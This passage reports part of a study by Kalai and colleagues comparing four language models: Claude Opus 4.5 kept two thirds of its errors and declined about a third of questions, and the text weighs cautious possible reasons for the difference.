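Claude Opus 4.5 kept two thirds of its errors, twice the share that the other three models kept. Without the check, it declined about a third of the questions, while the others declined between 1 and 7%. It may have declined many of the questions on which its answers would have varied, leaving mostly errors that it repeats. Kalai and colleagues ran all four models with default settings and did not design the test to compare them, so the difference could also have a simpler cause, such as how much each model reasons before it answers.
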